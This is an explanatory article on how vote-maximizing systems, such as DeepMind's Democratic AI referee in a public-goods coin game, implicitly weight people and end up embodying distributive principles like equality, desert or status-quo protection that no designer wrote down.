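# How optimizers for aggregate human approval end up embedding distributive principles nobody specified

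## What does it mean for a system to hold a distributive principle that nobody chose?

A distributive principle is a rule for dividing benefits or burdens among people, for instance equally, by contribution or by need. Computer scientists have built systems that learn from votes, ratings or comparisons how to divide money or goods among people. The designers of such a system may specify only a goal, such as winning as many votes as possible, and leave the division to training. The trained system still gives more to some people than to others, often regularly enough that an observer can describe the pattern. An *implicit principle* is a distributive principle that describes a system's allocations although no designer wrote it into the objective.

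Take a small case. One person receives ten coins and three others receive two each. The first puts five coins into a common fund and the others put in all they have, which makes eleven. The fund earns a return of 60 percent, so 17.6 coins now have to go back to four people who contributed unequally. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, ran experiments on a game of this kind, in which players choose how much to invest and a referee decides who gets what back. Here are five ways to pay out the fund:

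| Rule | To the person who held 10 and paid in 5 | To each person who held 2 and paid in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payouts | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Equal final holdings | 0.65 | 5.65 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins paid in | 2.51 | 5.03 |
| Everyone's contribution back, then the growth split equally | 6.65 | 3.65 |

The first person's payout ranges from 0.65 to 8 coins, and none of the rows is neutral. Paying nobody would also be an equal division, with everyone getting nothing, and a referee who drew lots would give everyone an equal chance.

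The top two rows are both forms of *equality*. They differ because "equal" is incomplete until someone specifies what to equalize and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry makes the same point about strict egalitarianism, the view that everyone should have the same level of material goods. It treats this view as a group of related principles that differ in how they measure goods and over what period. In the coin game, "strict egalitarian" means only the equal split of the common fund in the first row.

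Rows three and four express *desert*, the idea that people should receive what their effort, choices or contribution merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desert claim holds that someone deserves something because of a feature they have, called the "desert base". In row three the base is the number of coins people paid in. In row four it is the share of their own money they paid in, so starting out rich earns them nothing extra. Koster and colleagues call row three libertarian and row four liberal egalitarian. The first label can mislead, because libertarian philosophers generally object to imposing any pattern on holdings, and payment by contribution is a pattern. In surveys of fairness, "libertarian" refers to people who accept inequality even when luck caused it.

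The last row is a simple *status quo rule*, which takes what people already had as the baseline and limits departures from it. Equal payouts would leave the first person with 9.4 coins, fewer than the ten she started with, and the rule forbids that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice treats leaving holdings alone as a distributive position like any other, even though it can look neutral, because arguing against changing the present arrangement means arguing that it is morally preferable to the available alternatives.

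### Mechanisms and the formulas that score them

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what participants do or report into payouts or decisions. Auctions, voting systems and tax schedules are all mechanisms, and so is each row of the table. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a paper on language models as bidders, similarly defines a mechanism as specifying how participants' actions determine allocations and, where relevant, payments. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) formally defines it as a function from everything the participants report to a single outcome.

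A mechanism differs from a one-off division because people respond to it. Under equal payouts, each coin a player puts in adds 1.6 coins to the fund and returns 0.4 to the player. If payouts are proportional to contributions, each coin returns 1.6. A player who cares only about money will behave differently under the two rules, so a designer comparing them has to consider the fund each would produce as well as how each would split a given fund.

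To compare outcomes, the designer needs a score. A *social welfare function* is a formula that calculates a group's score from its members' outcomes. Conitzer and Sandholm use a common one, the sum of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. If utility is the number of coins received, every row of the table scores 17.6. The rows therefore tie in a single round, but a program that maximizes this sum still has to output one of them, and whatever breaks the tie determines who gets the money.

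An *approval optimizer* is a system trained to maximize votes, ratings or favourable comparisons summed over many people. Engineers mostly build such systems with one of two methods, or both.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to take high-reward actions more often. Nobody shows it the correct action. If the reward is a vote count, training moves the program towards whatever payouts won votes.

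In *learning from human comparisons*, people look at two outputs and pick the better one. Engineers fit a model that predicts these picks, then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. Developers of large language models use this method routinely.

### From hand-derived rules to learned ones

For decades economists derived mechanisms by hand. They stated a goal, such as the highest revenue for a seller, and looked for a rule that would achieve it even though participants may lie about their private information. Such rules are hard to find. Roger Myerson solved the revenue problem for a single item in 1981, but *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) still described the case of two bidders and two items as not completely resolved.

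Conitzer and Sandholm proposed using a computer to search for the mechanism. Their program would take as input the number of participants, the preferences each might have, the probability of each preference, and an objective. It would return the mechanism that scores best on that objective among those that give nobody a reason to lie. The general-purpose mechanisms of the time worked only under strong assumptions, often that participants could pay one another, and several famous impossibility results concern rules that must work for every conceivable set of preferences. A rule computed for one setting has to work only for the preferences possible in that setting. However, the problem must be solved again for each setting, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete, even with two participants, if the mechanism may not use chance. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast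 in all cases. Allowing lotteries over outcomes turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves well.

The field became known as automated mechanism design, a name that *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2003 paper by the same two researchers. The linear programs soon became too large to be practical. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two bidders and three items, where each bidder's value for an item is rounded to one of five levels and the program already has about a hundred thousand variables and four million constraints. Another group of researchers stopped listing every possible preference and began to estimate good mechanisms from samples of past behaviour, within families of rules simple enough to come with statistical guarantees.

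Dütting and colleagues then replaced the list with a neural network. The network takes bids as input and outputs who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training raises expected revenue subject to a constraint on *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting:

maximize E[Σᵢ pᵢ] subject to regretᵢ = 0 for every bidder i,

where pᵢ is the payment of bidder i and E is the average over the bidders the auction might face. In practice training drives regret close to zero without guaranteeing zero. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, follow the idea out of auctions and into taxes and redistribution, where the objective may be equality, total income or the votes of the people affected.

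Newer work expresses the rule as readable code or ordinary language. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which language models write candidate mechanisms as code and a search improves them against a stated metric. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) extends the approach to rules written in ordinary language. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Novikov writes that since 2023, learning systems have been both participants in mechanisms and designers of them. He stresses that automated design does not guarantee an optimal result.

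The division of labour has stayed the same since 2002. The designer supplies an objective and a *search space*, meaning the set of rules the algorithm can consider, and the algorithm returns a rule that depends on both. If the search space for the coin game contained only equal payouts, the algorithm would return equal payouts under any objective.

Curry and colleagues knew of no important market that used a mechanism produced by a very general method of this kind. People thus rarely use such methods on purpose, but they may often do so by accident. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine learning systems already combine many people's preferences into one decision, often by a rule that nobody has examined.

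### Three ways for a rule to go unspecified

"Nobody specified this rule" can mean that the rule follows from the objective by mathematics alone. Suppose a designer maximizes the sum of the square roots of everyone's final holdings, a standard way to express that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. Whenever a payout leaves one person richer than another, moving a small amount from the richer to the poorer raises the sum, because the square root rises faster at low values. The best payout of the 17.6 coins therefore leaves all four people with 5.65, the second row of the table. It scores 9.51, against 9.36 for equal payouts and 8.97 for payment by coins contributed. So a designer who picks the square root for convenience also picks equal holdings, even though the formula contains no instruction to equalize. An and Du describe the formulas that machine learning systems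 minimize in training as implicit aggregation rules for the same reason. For example, researchers have found that standard methods for learning from comparisons reproduce the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives each voter ranks below it.

The rule can also come from the people whose preferences are collected. Koster and colleagues set votes as the objective so that they would not have to build in values of their own. That objective does not specify equality or merit. If most voters think that people who pay more in should get more out, and vote accordingly, training will favour payment by contribution. Voters with other convictions would lead the same program, with the same objective, to a different rule. The designers have less influence in this case, but they still have some because, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, researchers who train a system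 on human preferences must decide which groups to sample and how to add the preferences up.

An engineer may also introduce a distributive principle through a technical choice made for other reasons. Koster and colleagues gave their system no memory of earlier rounds and prevented it from treating "player 1" differently from "player 3". They wanted a mechanism that people could understand and that did not track individuals. Both choices also limit which distributive rules the system can learn. Without memory, it cannot reward players for generosity in earlier rounds, even though many people would consider such rewards fair. Because it ignores labels, it must give the same treatment to players in the same position. Voting theorists call this second property anonymity and count it among the basic axioms of a fair procedure. Designers of auction networks adopt it partly because the networks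 then need less data. Other constraints on auctions protect the status quo. Dütting and colleagues built their network so that it never charges bidders more than the value they reported for what they receive. Economists impose this condition so that nobody loses by taking part, and it also protects whatever truthful bidders had before the auction.

In principle, an experimenter can tell these sources apart by changing one and holding the others fixed. A rule that changes when new voters arrive depends partly on the voters, and one that changes when engineers give the system a memory depends partly on the architecture. In practice, a rule will often have several sources, because voters' opinions reach the system only through a sample, a ballot and a model, all of which somebody designed.

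"Nobody chose it" is best read narrowly, to mean that no one wrote the rule down or picked it over its rivals. A designer can choose an objective without knowing what rule follows from it, just as people often accept premises without seeing what they imply. The designer who took the square root for convenience may be surprised to learn who ends up with the coins. There is still a case for holding the designer responsible for everything that follows from the objective, since the designer could have worked out the consequences. The argument against treating the status quo as neutral also applies equally to a vote count.

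### A description of behaviour is not a part inside the machine

The evidence usually shows only that a principle describes what such a system does, which is a weaker claim than that the system holds the principle as a person might. Imagine a referee that is just a long table listing the payouts for every possible set of contributions. If each entry divides the fund equally, "divide the fund equally" describes the referee perfectly, even though the table doesn't contain that general rule. A neural network could be like the table, or it could contain some internal quantity that tracks equality and determines the payouts. Its payouts alone may not be enough to tell which.

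Koster and colleagues' system has no memory, so they could draw its behaviour as a surface that links the players' relative contributions to their shares of the fund. They judge that people can put this behaviour into words, but report that it does not fit readily under any single philosophy of justice. Both claims describe the system's behaviour and do not require the network to contain a concept of fairness.

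If all four players start with ten coins, payment by coins contributed and payment by the share of one's own coins contributed give identical payouts in every round. An observer who watched only such games could describe the referee by either rule and be right each time. The payouts differ when one player starts with ten coins and the others with two. With the contributions in the table above, the richest player gets 8 coins under the first rule and 2.51 under the second.

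## Why does maximizing votes amount to weighting some people more than others?

A system that maximizes votes by handing out coins can weight some people more than others. Every ballot counts equally, but a coin can affect one person's vote much more than another's.

Suppose person i approves of the payouts with probability Pᵢ, which depends on xᵢ, the coins that i receives. The expected number of approving votes is the sum of these probabilities:

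V = P₁(x₁) + P₂(x₂) + … + Pₙ(xₙ)

Giving person i one more coin raises V by about Pᵢ′(xᵢ), the slope of i's approval curve. If a coin raises one voter's chance of approving from 50 to 58 percent and another's from 50 to 52, it adds 0.08 expected votes when given to the first voter and 0.02 when given to the second. A *welfare weight* is how much one more unit of benefit to a given person adds to the optimizer's objective, so the slope is the weight. The first voter's weight is four times the second's, although no designer chose that ratio.

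With a fixed fund, the optimizer gains by moving coins from people with shallow slopes to people with steep ones. If slopes flatten as people receive more, it stops when

Pᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for everyone who receives anything,

where λ is the number of votes that the last coin buys. By then the slopes are equal, and the earlier difference in weights has become a difference in payouts.

Suppose a person's vote depends on how much more utility these payouts give them than a rival's would. Then the slope, the change in their approval per extra coin, is the utility that coin brings multiplied by the change in approval per unit of utility. A charity with no interest in votes would also care about the first factor, but the second measures only how easily the person's vote moves.

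### Voters who compare ratios and voters who compare differences

Economists worked out the consequences for elections decades before anyone trained a neural network on votes. Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, modelled an election whose candidates cannot predict each vote exactly. In the version with two vote-seeking candidates, who offer policies a and b, voter i chooses a with probability

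uᵢ(a) / (uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b)),

where uᵢ is i's utility, which must be positive. A voter who values a at 3 and b at 1 picks a three times out of four. Coughlin and Nitzan proved that the election produces the policy with the highest *Nash welfare*, which is the product of everyone's utilities. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of log uᵢ.

The logarithm comes from the slope. Hold b fixed and raise uᵢ(a) slightly. The probability rises at the rate uᵢ(b) / (uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b))². When both candidates offer the same policy, this simplifies to uᵢ / (2uᵢ)², or 1/(4uᵢ). A voter whose utility is 2 thus has a weight of 1/8, and one whose utility is 10 has a weight of 1/40. If one candidate then adjusts the policy a little, changing each utility by duᵢ, the expected vote changes by

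Σ duᵢ / (4uᵢ) = ¼ × the change in Σ log uᵢ,

because the derivative of log u is 1/u.

This argument assumes that utilities are concave, so each equal step in the same direction adds no more benefit than the last. If both candidates offer a policy that does not maximize Σ log uᵢ, either can win votes by taking a small step towards the maximum. At the maximum, no small step wins votes, and because utilities are concave, no large step does either. The candidates also cannot settle on two different policies. Either could get half the expected vote by copying the other, so a stable policy must limit every rival policy to half or less, and only the policy that maximizes Σ log uᵢ does so.

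Coughlin and Nitzan also interpret the result as the policy most likely to win everyone's vote at once. This fits with the score being a product, since one very unhappy voter pulls it towards zero.

In the coin game's opening example, the first player had kept five coins, the other three had kept none, and the fund held 17.6. If utility is the number of coins a player ends up with, the product of the four utilities is largest when each player holds 5.65. Two referees seeking these players' votes would therefore converge on equal final holdings. This happens even if no voter cares about equality, because each compares her holdings under the two referees as a ratio, and a coin changes that ratio more when she has few.

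If votes instead depend on the difference uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b), and a unit of utility moves everyone's vote equally at a tie, then the weights on utility are all the same, and candidates who reach a stable outcome maximize the plain sum of utilities. Duggan's survey of these models, *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (2004), shows that the two results are the same theorem with utility measured on different scales. The ratio formula is a logistic curve in log uᵢ(a) − log uᵢ(b), so a voter who compares ratios of u behaves like one who compares differences in log u.

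The choice of formula can still decide who gets the money. Suppose twelve coins are divided between two people, and the first gets two units of utility from each coin while the second gets one. The sum of their utilities is highest when the first person takes all twelve. The product is highest when each gets six, because doubling one person's utility function doubles the product for every division and so doesn't change how the divisions rank. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, derives the same two formulas without an election. Which one follows depends on whether one thinks differences or ratios of welfare can be compared between people.

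Many economists call the plain sum utilitarian, a label Duggan is wary of. In his model, a voter's approval probabilities and an assumption about the random part of the vote determine the voter's utility function. Assuming that everybody's vote responds equally to a unit of utility makes these functions comparable, but Duggan sees no special moral basis for the comparison. His objection seems right, because a person who would suffer badly from a loss but votes the same way regardless has almost no weight in a vote count. *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks and Duggan, 2005) uses the more general benchmark of a weighted sum of utilities.

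Strength of feeling affects the count only when votes are uncertain. Suppose three voters' favourite levels of some tax are 0, 0 and 9, and their utility falls with the square of the distance from their favourite. The sum of utilities is highest at the mean, 3. If each voter picks the nearer candidate, both candidates go to the median, 0, and the third voter's strong dislike of 0 makes no difference. Duggan adds that the change from the mean to the median is not abrupt. When voters are almost predictable, no fixed pair of policies is stable, and the candidates randomize over policies close to the median.

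Turnout can also give more weight to stronger preferences. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) consider an electorate where 51 percent slightly prefer A and 49 percent strongly prefer B. If everyone has to vote, A wins. If voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people with more at stake turn out at higher rates, and they prove that in large elections the majority then chooses the option with the greater total benefit. This result depends on the threshold for winning. If A needs two thirds of the votes, the rule works like a welfare function that gives B's supporters four times the weight of A's. The same people with the same preferences can thus have different weights under different voting rules.

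### Money for the persuadable

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, applied this reasoning directly to income. Two parties promise taxes and transfers that add up to zero. Voters care about what they can consume and also about everything else that distinguishes the parties, such as ideology or the candidates' personalities. The parties know the effect of money on each voter but can only estimate the voter's other leanings. Lindbeck and Weibull show that in any stable outcome both parties promise the same redistribution, and if each voter can receive a separate transfer it satisfies

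vᵢ′(cᵢ) × fᵢ(0) = λ.

Here cᵢ is what voter i consumes after taxes and transfers, and vᵢ′ is the utility i gains per unit of extra consumption. fᵢ(0) is the probability density of i being indifferent between the parties when both offer the same transfers. It is large for a voter who could go either way and small for a loyal one.

If fᵢ(0) is the same for everyone, selfish voters and vote-maximizing parties produce the income distribution that an all-powerful utilitarian government would choose. If it differs, persuadable voters gain at the expense of loyal ones. Suppose three equally large groups have incomes of 10, 20 and 60, the utility of consumption is logarithmic, and the uncertainty about voters' leanings is logistic. Lindbeck and Weibull prove that a stable outcome exists for this utility function and distribution. When both parties offer the same transfers, each poor voter has an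 88 percent chance of voting for party A, each rich voter has the same chance of voting for party B, and the middle group is evenly divided.

With logarithmic utility vᵢ′ is 1/cᵢ, so consumption is proportional to fᵢ(0), which is 0.25 for the middle group and 0.105 for the other two. Both parties therefore promise 48.9 to each person in the middle group and 20.5 to everybody else. The middle group, which started with 20, ends up richer than the group that started with 60. Party A offers its poor supporters no more than B does, since most of them will vote for A anyway. Lindbeck and Weibull describe the pattern as an extreme form of "Director's law", the economist George Stigler's name for redistribution that favours the middle class.

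Which voters count as persuadable depends partly on whether people can abstain. Lindbeck and Weibull also let voters stay at home when the parties seem too similar. If many do, the parties most favour groups who are unsure whether to vote, and who lean moderately towards one party or the other. Voters in the exact middle lose their advantage because they tend not to vote.

### Five to one in the coin game

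Koster and colleagues trained their redistribution system on simulated players whose votes followed an explicit formula, so the weights can be calculated exactly. Each simulated player compared two referees after ten rounds with each and voted for the new one with probability

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4dᵢ)).

dᵢ is the player's total payout under the new referee minus their total under the rival, with the difference divided by eᵢ, the player's endowment per round. Koster and colleagues used payout relative to endowment because it had best predicted real votes in their pilot games. Training maximized the sum of the players' probabilities of voting for the new referee.

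The slope of a logistic curve is P(1 − P) times its steepness, so one more coin for player i adds

1.4 × Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) / eᵢ

expected votes. When the player is undecided, Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) is ¼ and the weight is 0.35/eᵢ. That is 0.175 votes for a player endowed with 2 coins and 0.035 for one endowed with 10. Near a tie, then, the objective values a coin for the poorer player five times as highly as a coin for the richer one. The ratio comes entirely from dividing by endowment. Replacing 1.4 with another number would scale both weights and leave them at five to one, which may be part of why Koster and colleagues obtained similar mechanisms over a wide range of values.

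The formula is a plain sum of utilities, with the same weight of 0.35 for everyone, when payout is measured per coin of endowment, but it strongly favours the poor when payout is measured in coins. Both descriptions are correct. Duggan's doubts about comparing utilities apply here too, because someone had to decide that doubling a person's endowment benefits everyone by the same amount.

All five ways of paying out the 17.6 coins give the same total, but they score differently if we divide each player's payout by that player's endowment and add up the results. Equal final holdings score highest, at 8.54. Paying players according to the share of their own coins they contributed scores 7.79, and equal payouts score 7.04. Returning contributions and splitting the growth equally scores 6.14, and paying according to the number of coins contributed scores 5.60.

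These scores assume that every voter is near a tie. Away from it the weights shrink quickly:

| Chance of voting for the new referee | Endowment 2: total lead over the rival's payouts | Endowment 2: votes added by one more coin | Endowment 10: total lead over the rival's payouts | Endowment 10: votes added by one more coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 coins | 0.175 | 0 coins | 0.035 |
| 75% | 1.6 coins | 0.131 | 7.8 coins | 0.026 |
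| 90% | 3.1 coins | 0.063 | 15.7 coins | 0.013 |
| 99% | 6.6 coins | 0.007 | 32.8 coins | 0.001 |

Once a poorer player is just over four coins ahead across the whole game, another coin for that player adds no more votes than a coin for an undecided rich player. The curve is symmetric, so weights shrink equally for players who are likely to reject the new referee. A badly disappointed player with a 1 percent chance of approving has the same tiny weight as a contented one with a 99 percent chance.

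Maximizing expected votes can therefore mean treating people in identical positions differently. Suppose two players, each endowed with 2 coins, are both four coins worse off than under the rival, and the system has four more coins to give. Giving them two coins each would leave both with a 20 percent chance of approving, for a total of 0.40 expected votes. Giving all four to one player would raise that player's chance to 50 percent and leave the other's at 6, for a total of 0.56. Below 50 percent, the curve gets steeper as a voter becomes better off, so the system gains more by concentrating the coins on one player. If both players start from a tie instead, splitting the coins wins 1.60 expected votes and concentrating them wins 1.44. Whether the formula favours treating equals equally thus depends on whether the system is ahead or behind. Koster and colleagues' network could not favour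 one player over another with the same endowment and contribution in a round, because they had built it to ignore which player was which. Coughlin and Nitzan's ratio formula avoids the problem when utilities are concave, because its slope always falls as a voter becomes better off.

### Many votes or just enough

A politician usually wants to win, and a landslide may be worth no more than a narrow majority. That objective gives voters different weights.

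Suppose a referee divides nine coins among three voters. A voter who gets nothing never approves, one who gets 3 coins has a 65 percent chance of approving, and one who gets 4.5 has a 90 percent chance. The votes are independent.

| Division | Expected votes | Chance of at least two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.95 | 72% |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 1.80 | 81% |

A referee who maximizes expected votes prefers an equal division among the three voters, but one who needs only a majority does better by giving shares to two voters and nothing to the third.

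Lindbeck and Weibull's analysis explains the difference. With an odd number of independent voters, one more coin for voter i raises the chance of winning by

(the probability that all the other votes tie) × Pᵢ′.

The slope still matters, but it is now multiplied by the chance that i's vote decides the outcome. In the second row of the table, each paid voter is decisive with a probability of 90 percent, because the unpaid voter never approves and the other paid voter usually does. The unpaid voter would be decisive only when the two paid voters disagree, which happens 18 percent of the time. So neglecting someone can lower that person's weight further.

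Lindbeck and Weibull find that, in large electorates, maximizing expected votes and maximizing the chance of winning give the same conditions for a stable outcome if the parties are equally popular. If one party is ahead, parties trying to win both shift money towards the leading party's sympathizers. Setting aside one of these sympathizers leaves the remaining electorate closer to a tie, so that voter is more likely to be decisive. Duggan shows that the two objectives can also differ in small electorates, using an example with three voters. One voter loses twice as much from a small policy change as each of the other two gains. The change leaves the expected vote almost the same but raises the chance of a majority, so the policy that maximizes votes is not stable when candidates want only to win.

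If there is no uncertainty and voters care only about money, dividing a fixed sum has no stable answer, whether parties maximize expected votes or their chance of winning. Lindbeck and Weibull explain that whatever one party proposes, the other can take a little from one person, spread it over everyone else, and win all the votes but one. The parties therefore have to randomize their proposals. Laslier (2005), in *Party Objectives in the “Divide a Dollar” Electoral Competition*, studied this contest with three groups of unequal size, any two of which form a majority. Parties that maximize expected votes treat all individuals alike on average, while those that maximize the chance of winning favour individuals in small groups. A group of 20 can complete a majority just as a group of 45 can, and the same sum gives each member of the smaller group more.

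Koster and colleagues' experiment closely matched the expected-vote objective. After voting, the four human players played a few more rounds, and each referee's chance of running them equalled its share of the votes. A referee with three votes had a 75 percent chance, for example. Every additional vote therefore raised a referee's chance, and players had no reason to vote strategically.

### When payouts change behaviour

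The weights so far are local, meaning that they give the value of the next coin from a particular starting point and change as the payouts or the rival's payouts change. A five-to-one ratio of weights therefore does not mean that the poorer player should receive five times as much, or that the finished system will pay out in that proportion.

They also don't account for how people respond. With 17.6 coins in the fund and weights of 0.175 and 0.035, the obvious move is to pay the richest player nothing. The other three would get 5.87 coins each, and the sum of each player's payout divided by their endowment would be 8.80, higher than under any of the five rules. But the richest player put in five of the eleven coins. If she keeps them next time, the fund falls to 9.6 coins, the others get 3.20 each, and this sum drops to 4.80, lower than under any of the five rules.

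The preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a second system, trained on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to raise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the system learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. In games with people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out as well. Lindbeck and Weibull avoid this problem by assuming that taxes and transfers don't change people's pre-tax incomes.

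A fuller calculation adds the votes that a person's behaviour brings in from others. If the richest player contributes one more coin, the fund grows by 1.6 coins. Paying these to undecided players who hold 2 coins each adds 1.6 × 0.175, or 0.28 votes. That is eight times what paying her a coin adds through her own vote, so paying her may help a system maximize votes over a whole game, even though her vote is the most expensive of the four.

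## What rule did a system trained to win votes discover?

In the coin game, the three poorer players have most of the votes, but the richest player has the most to put into the fund. A referee who wants votes has to please the poorer players while keeping the richest one contributing. Koster and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind and three British universities, trained a neural network on this problem and then put its payouts to a vote among more than three thousand people. They called the method Democratic AI.

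### The game

The researchers recruited players online in Britain and the United States, put them in groups of four, and paid each up to £8, part of which depended on the coins they won. One player, the *head*, received 10 coins at the start of every round. The other three, the *tails*, each received the same smaller or equal amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The head was chosen at random, and each player's endowment stayed the same throughout the game. In each round, the players privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, a person or an algorithm divided it among the players, and all four then saw what everyone had given and received.

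Each group first played ten rounds without a referee, with the fund returned in equal shares, then ten under referee A and ten under referee B. One was the trained network and the other was a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. Nobody told the players how either referee worked, so they had to learn it from their payouts. They then voted on which referee should run four more paid rounds.

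### Where the standard rules go wrong

The network's three rivals were standard rules for dividing the fund. In the coin game's opening example, with 17.6 coins in the fund, the strict egalitarian rule paid everyone 4.4, and the libertarian rule paid the head 8 and each tail 3.2. The liberal egalitarian rule divided the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave. The head had given half of her coins and the three tails all of theirs, so the fractions added up to 3.5. The head got 0.5/3.5 of the fund, or 2.51 coins, and each tail got 1/3.5, or 5.03.

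The head also keeps whatever she doesn't put in. This is what she would hold at the end of the round if she gave nothing, half or everything, while the tails went on giving all they had:

| Rule | Head gives 0 | Head gives 5 | Head gives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 12.40 | 9.40 | 6.40 |
| Libertarian | 10.00 | 13.00 | 16.00 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10.00 | 7.51 | 6.40 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the head player does best by contributing nothing and taking an equal share of what the tail players contribute. The tail players have the same incentive to contribute nothing. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues saw contributions fall over the ten rounds of equal payouts, as they had in many earlier studies of such games.

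The libertarian rule removes the temptation, and contributions rose under it, but it preserves the inequality that chance created. If everyone gives everything, the head ends the round with 16 coins and each tail with 3.2, the same five-to-one ratio they started with. The tails are three of the four voters, and they have reason to hope for a rule that gives them more.

The liberal egalitarian rule gives the tails more, but it makes giving a bad deal for the head. When the tails give everything and the head gives c coins, her payout is

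1.6 × (6 + c) × (c/10) / (3 + c/10) = 1.6c(6 + c) / (30 + c).

The head gets back 0.36 for her first coin and 0.86 for her tenth, so she loses money on every coin she gives. A head who cares only about money keeps all ten. A tail profits from giving, and gets back 5.03 for two coins when the head gives five. But if the head gives nothing, each tail's payout drops to 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule.

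How much the head loses depends on how poor the tails are. If all four players give everything, the liberal egalitarian rule pays each of them a quarter of the fund. When each tail starts with e coins, that quarter is 0.4 × (10 + 3e), which is more than the ten coins the head could have kept only if e is greater than 5. So the head ends up with more by giving everything than by giving nothing when the tails start with 6, 8 or 10 coins, and with less when they start with 2 or 4.

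People behaved roughly as one would expect from this arithmetic. Tails with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, while the heads in their groups did not raise their contributions over the ten rounds. Heads also gave less when the tails were poorer. In an example that Koster and colleagues plot, the head stops contributing altogether and everyone's payouts decline, though human heads were less drastic on average.

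In a follow-up, *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a referee against copies of itself. They add that a referee has to allow for how quickly real people notice what their contributions earn, and for voters who may care about more than their own payouts.

### Training on imitation players

Training a network this way takes millions of games, far too many to play with people, so Koster and colleagues used simulated players for most of them. They trained a neural network to imitate a human player, using data from about 4,000 pilot participants. The network received everyone's endowment, latest contribution and latest payout, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and output a probability for each number of coins the player might give next. The researchers checked its predictions on 384 new people. Copies of this network served as the *virtual players*, which voted by the logistic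 formula that compares payouts relative to endowment.

The referee was a separate network that took in three numbers for each player (the endowment, the coins given and the fraction given) and returned four positive shares that added up to one. So it always paid out the whole fund, and anything it withheld from one player went to the others.

The referee also needed an opponent to beat. To find a strong one, the researchers wrote a family of rules with two dials, v and w:

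payout = v × (relative part) + (1 − v) × (absolute part)

absolute part = 1.6 × [w × own coins + (1 − w) × average coins of the others]

The relative part has the same form, with fractions of endowment in place of coins and a scaling factor that makes the payouts add up to the fund. Setting w = 1 and v = 0 gives the libertarian rule, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian one. If w = ¼, everyone gets an equal share whatever v is.

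In a simulated tournament among nine parameter settings, the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, though some of its wins were narrow. Koster and colleagues report in their preprint that it won 53.3 percent of the vote against the libertarian rule and 50.6 percent against the rule halfway between the two. The liberal egalitarian rule then served as the opponent throughout training.

Each of 10,000 training steps simulated 512 games under the network and 512 under this opponent, paired them up and counted 2,048 votes. The step then adjusted the network so that it would win more. A payout influences votes in two ways. It changes what a player earned, which enters the voting formula directly, and ordinary calculus gives the size of this effect. It also changes what players contribute in later rounds. Calculus can't follow that path, because virtual players choose whole numbers of coins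 at random. The researchers dealt with this by maximizing

S = J + J* × Σ log p(contribution),

where J is the number of votes, J* is the same number held constant, and the sum runs over all players and over rounds 2 to 10. Round 1 drops out because players make their first contributions before they have seen any payout. The sum pushes the network towards payouts that make certain contributions more likely, namely those that occurred in games where it won many votes. Nobody had to tell the network that an underpaid head stops giving. If that happens in the simulation and costs votes, the sum registers it.

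After training, new groups of people played under the network and under rival rules. The researchers added these games to the data, improved the virtual players, and retrained the referee. They named the final version the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism.

### Pay by share, with almost nothing below half

The learned rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian one in paying players according to the fraction of their endowment they give, but it is much harsher on those who give little. Koster and colleagues found that players got almost nothing back unless they gave about half of what they had. In a summary for general readers, they add that the rule especially rewarded the players who gave the largest fractions.

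Suppose the tail players give everything and the head player gives three of her ten coins. The liberal egalitarian rule returns 1.31 coins to her, while the learned rule returns almost none and divides nearly everything her three coins earned among the tail players.

The games in which all four players started with ten coins isolate the effect of this harshness, because there were no poorer players to favour and the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical when endowments are equal. Tacchetti and colleagues report that in these games the network overcompensated people who gave to the fund. They suggest that this helped players, who didn't know the rule, learn sooner that giving was profitable.

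The voting formula may be another reason. If one player gives 3 coins in every round and the other three give 9 each, the fund is 48. Proportional payouts are 4.8 for the low giver and 14.4 for each of the others. A referee who pays the low giver nothing can pay the others 16 each. After ten such rounds, the formula gives each of the three a 90 percent chance of preferring the harsh referee, and the low giver a chance of about 0.1 percent. The harsh referee's expected total is 2.7 of the four votes, compared with 2 if both referees were identical. A referee can lose only one vote per player, however unhappy that player is, so taking a lot from one and spreading it over three wins votes even if nobody changes their behaviour. Real low givers would presumably start giving more, which would change these figures.

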